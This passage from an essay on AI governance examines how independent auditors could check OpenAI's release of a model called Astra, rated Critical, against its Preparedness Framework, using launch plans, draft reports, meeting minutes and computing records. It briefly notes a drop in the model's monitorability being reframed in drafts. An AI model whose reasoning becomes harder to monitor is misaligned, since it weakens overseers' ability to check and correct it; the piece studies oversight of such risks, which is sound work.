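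Giving more points for a changed release would help, but developers could adapt to that too, for example by adding two spare weeks to every schedule and announcing them as a safety delay.

### What an auditor with access could check

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine developers' confidential records and publish their conclusions. They argue that public information rarely shows "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". They want auditors to have secure access to material such as governance records, figures on how a company allocates its computing power, and staff interviews. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

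They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access and relies less on what the company says. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and auditors could rule out major deception by the company only at the fourth.

In Astra's case, the most useful record might be the launch plan from before 6 August, the night OpenAI decided it could not rule out Critical. Comparing the planned date with 3 September would show how long the delay really was. Computing records could confirm that the paused work had stopped. An auditor could also check when OpenAI specified its safeguards for a Critical model. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified them, and OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before it formally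 rated Astra Critical.

Dated drafts of the Capabilities Report would show whether the findings changed before they reached the people who decided. If an early draft described the drop in monitorability as a reason to wait and the final version described it as a subject for further research, the auditor could ask who made the change and what new evidence they had. Minutes of the Safety Advisory Group's meetings could show whether anyone objected. The decision memo could show whether the leaders had seen the last round of safeguard tests before they approved the release, and whether any result would have made them wait.

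An auditor could also settle much of the argument about risk tiers by checking whether a document from before 3 September assesses Astra's loss-of-control risk. OpenAI promises in its governance framework to review the tiers when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk. Its written justification for accepting the risk should also name foreseeable conditions that could undermine that justification. If the document exists, the dispute is only about publication. If it doesn't, OpenAI did not do what it promised in the framework, regardless of what it had to publish.

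Staff who expect an audit may write their minutes and memos with the auditor in mind. Version histories and messages sent at the time are harder to alter afterwards, and interviews may reveal that executives decided on the launch in a conversation before the meeting. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and want auditors to set their own criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has chosen. An auditor could do this by picking an adverse finding after the release, without telling the company in advance which one, and following it from the test log to the meeting where someone decided what to do about it.
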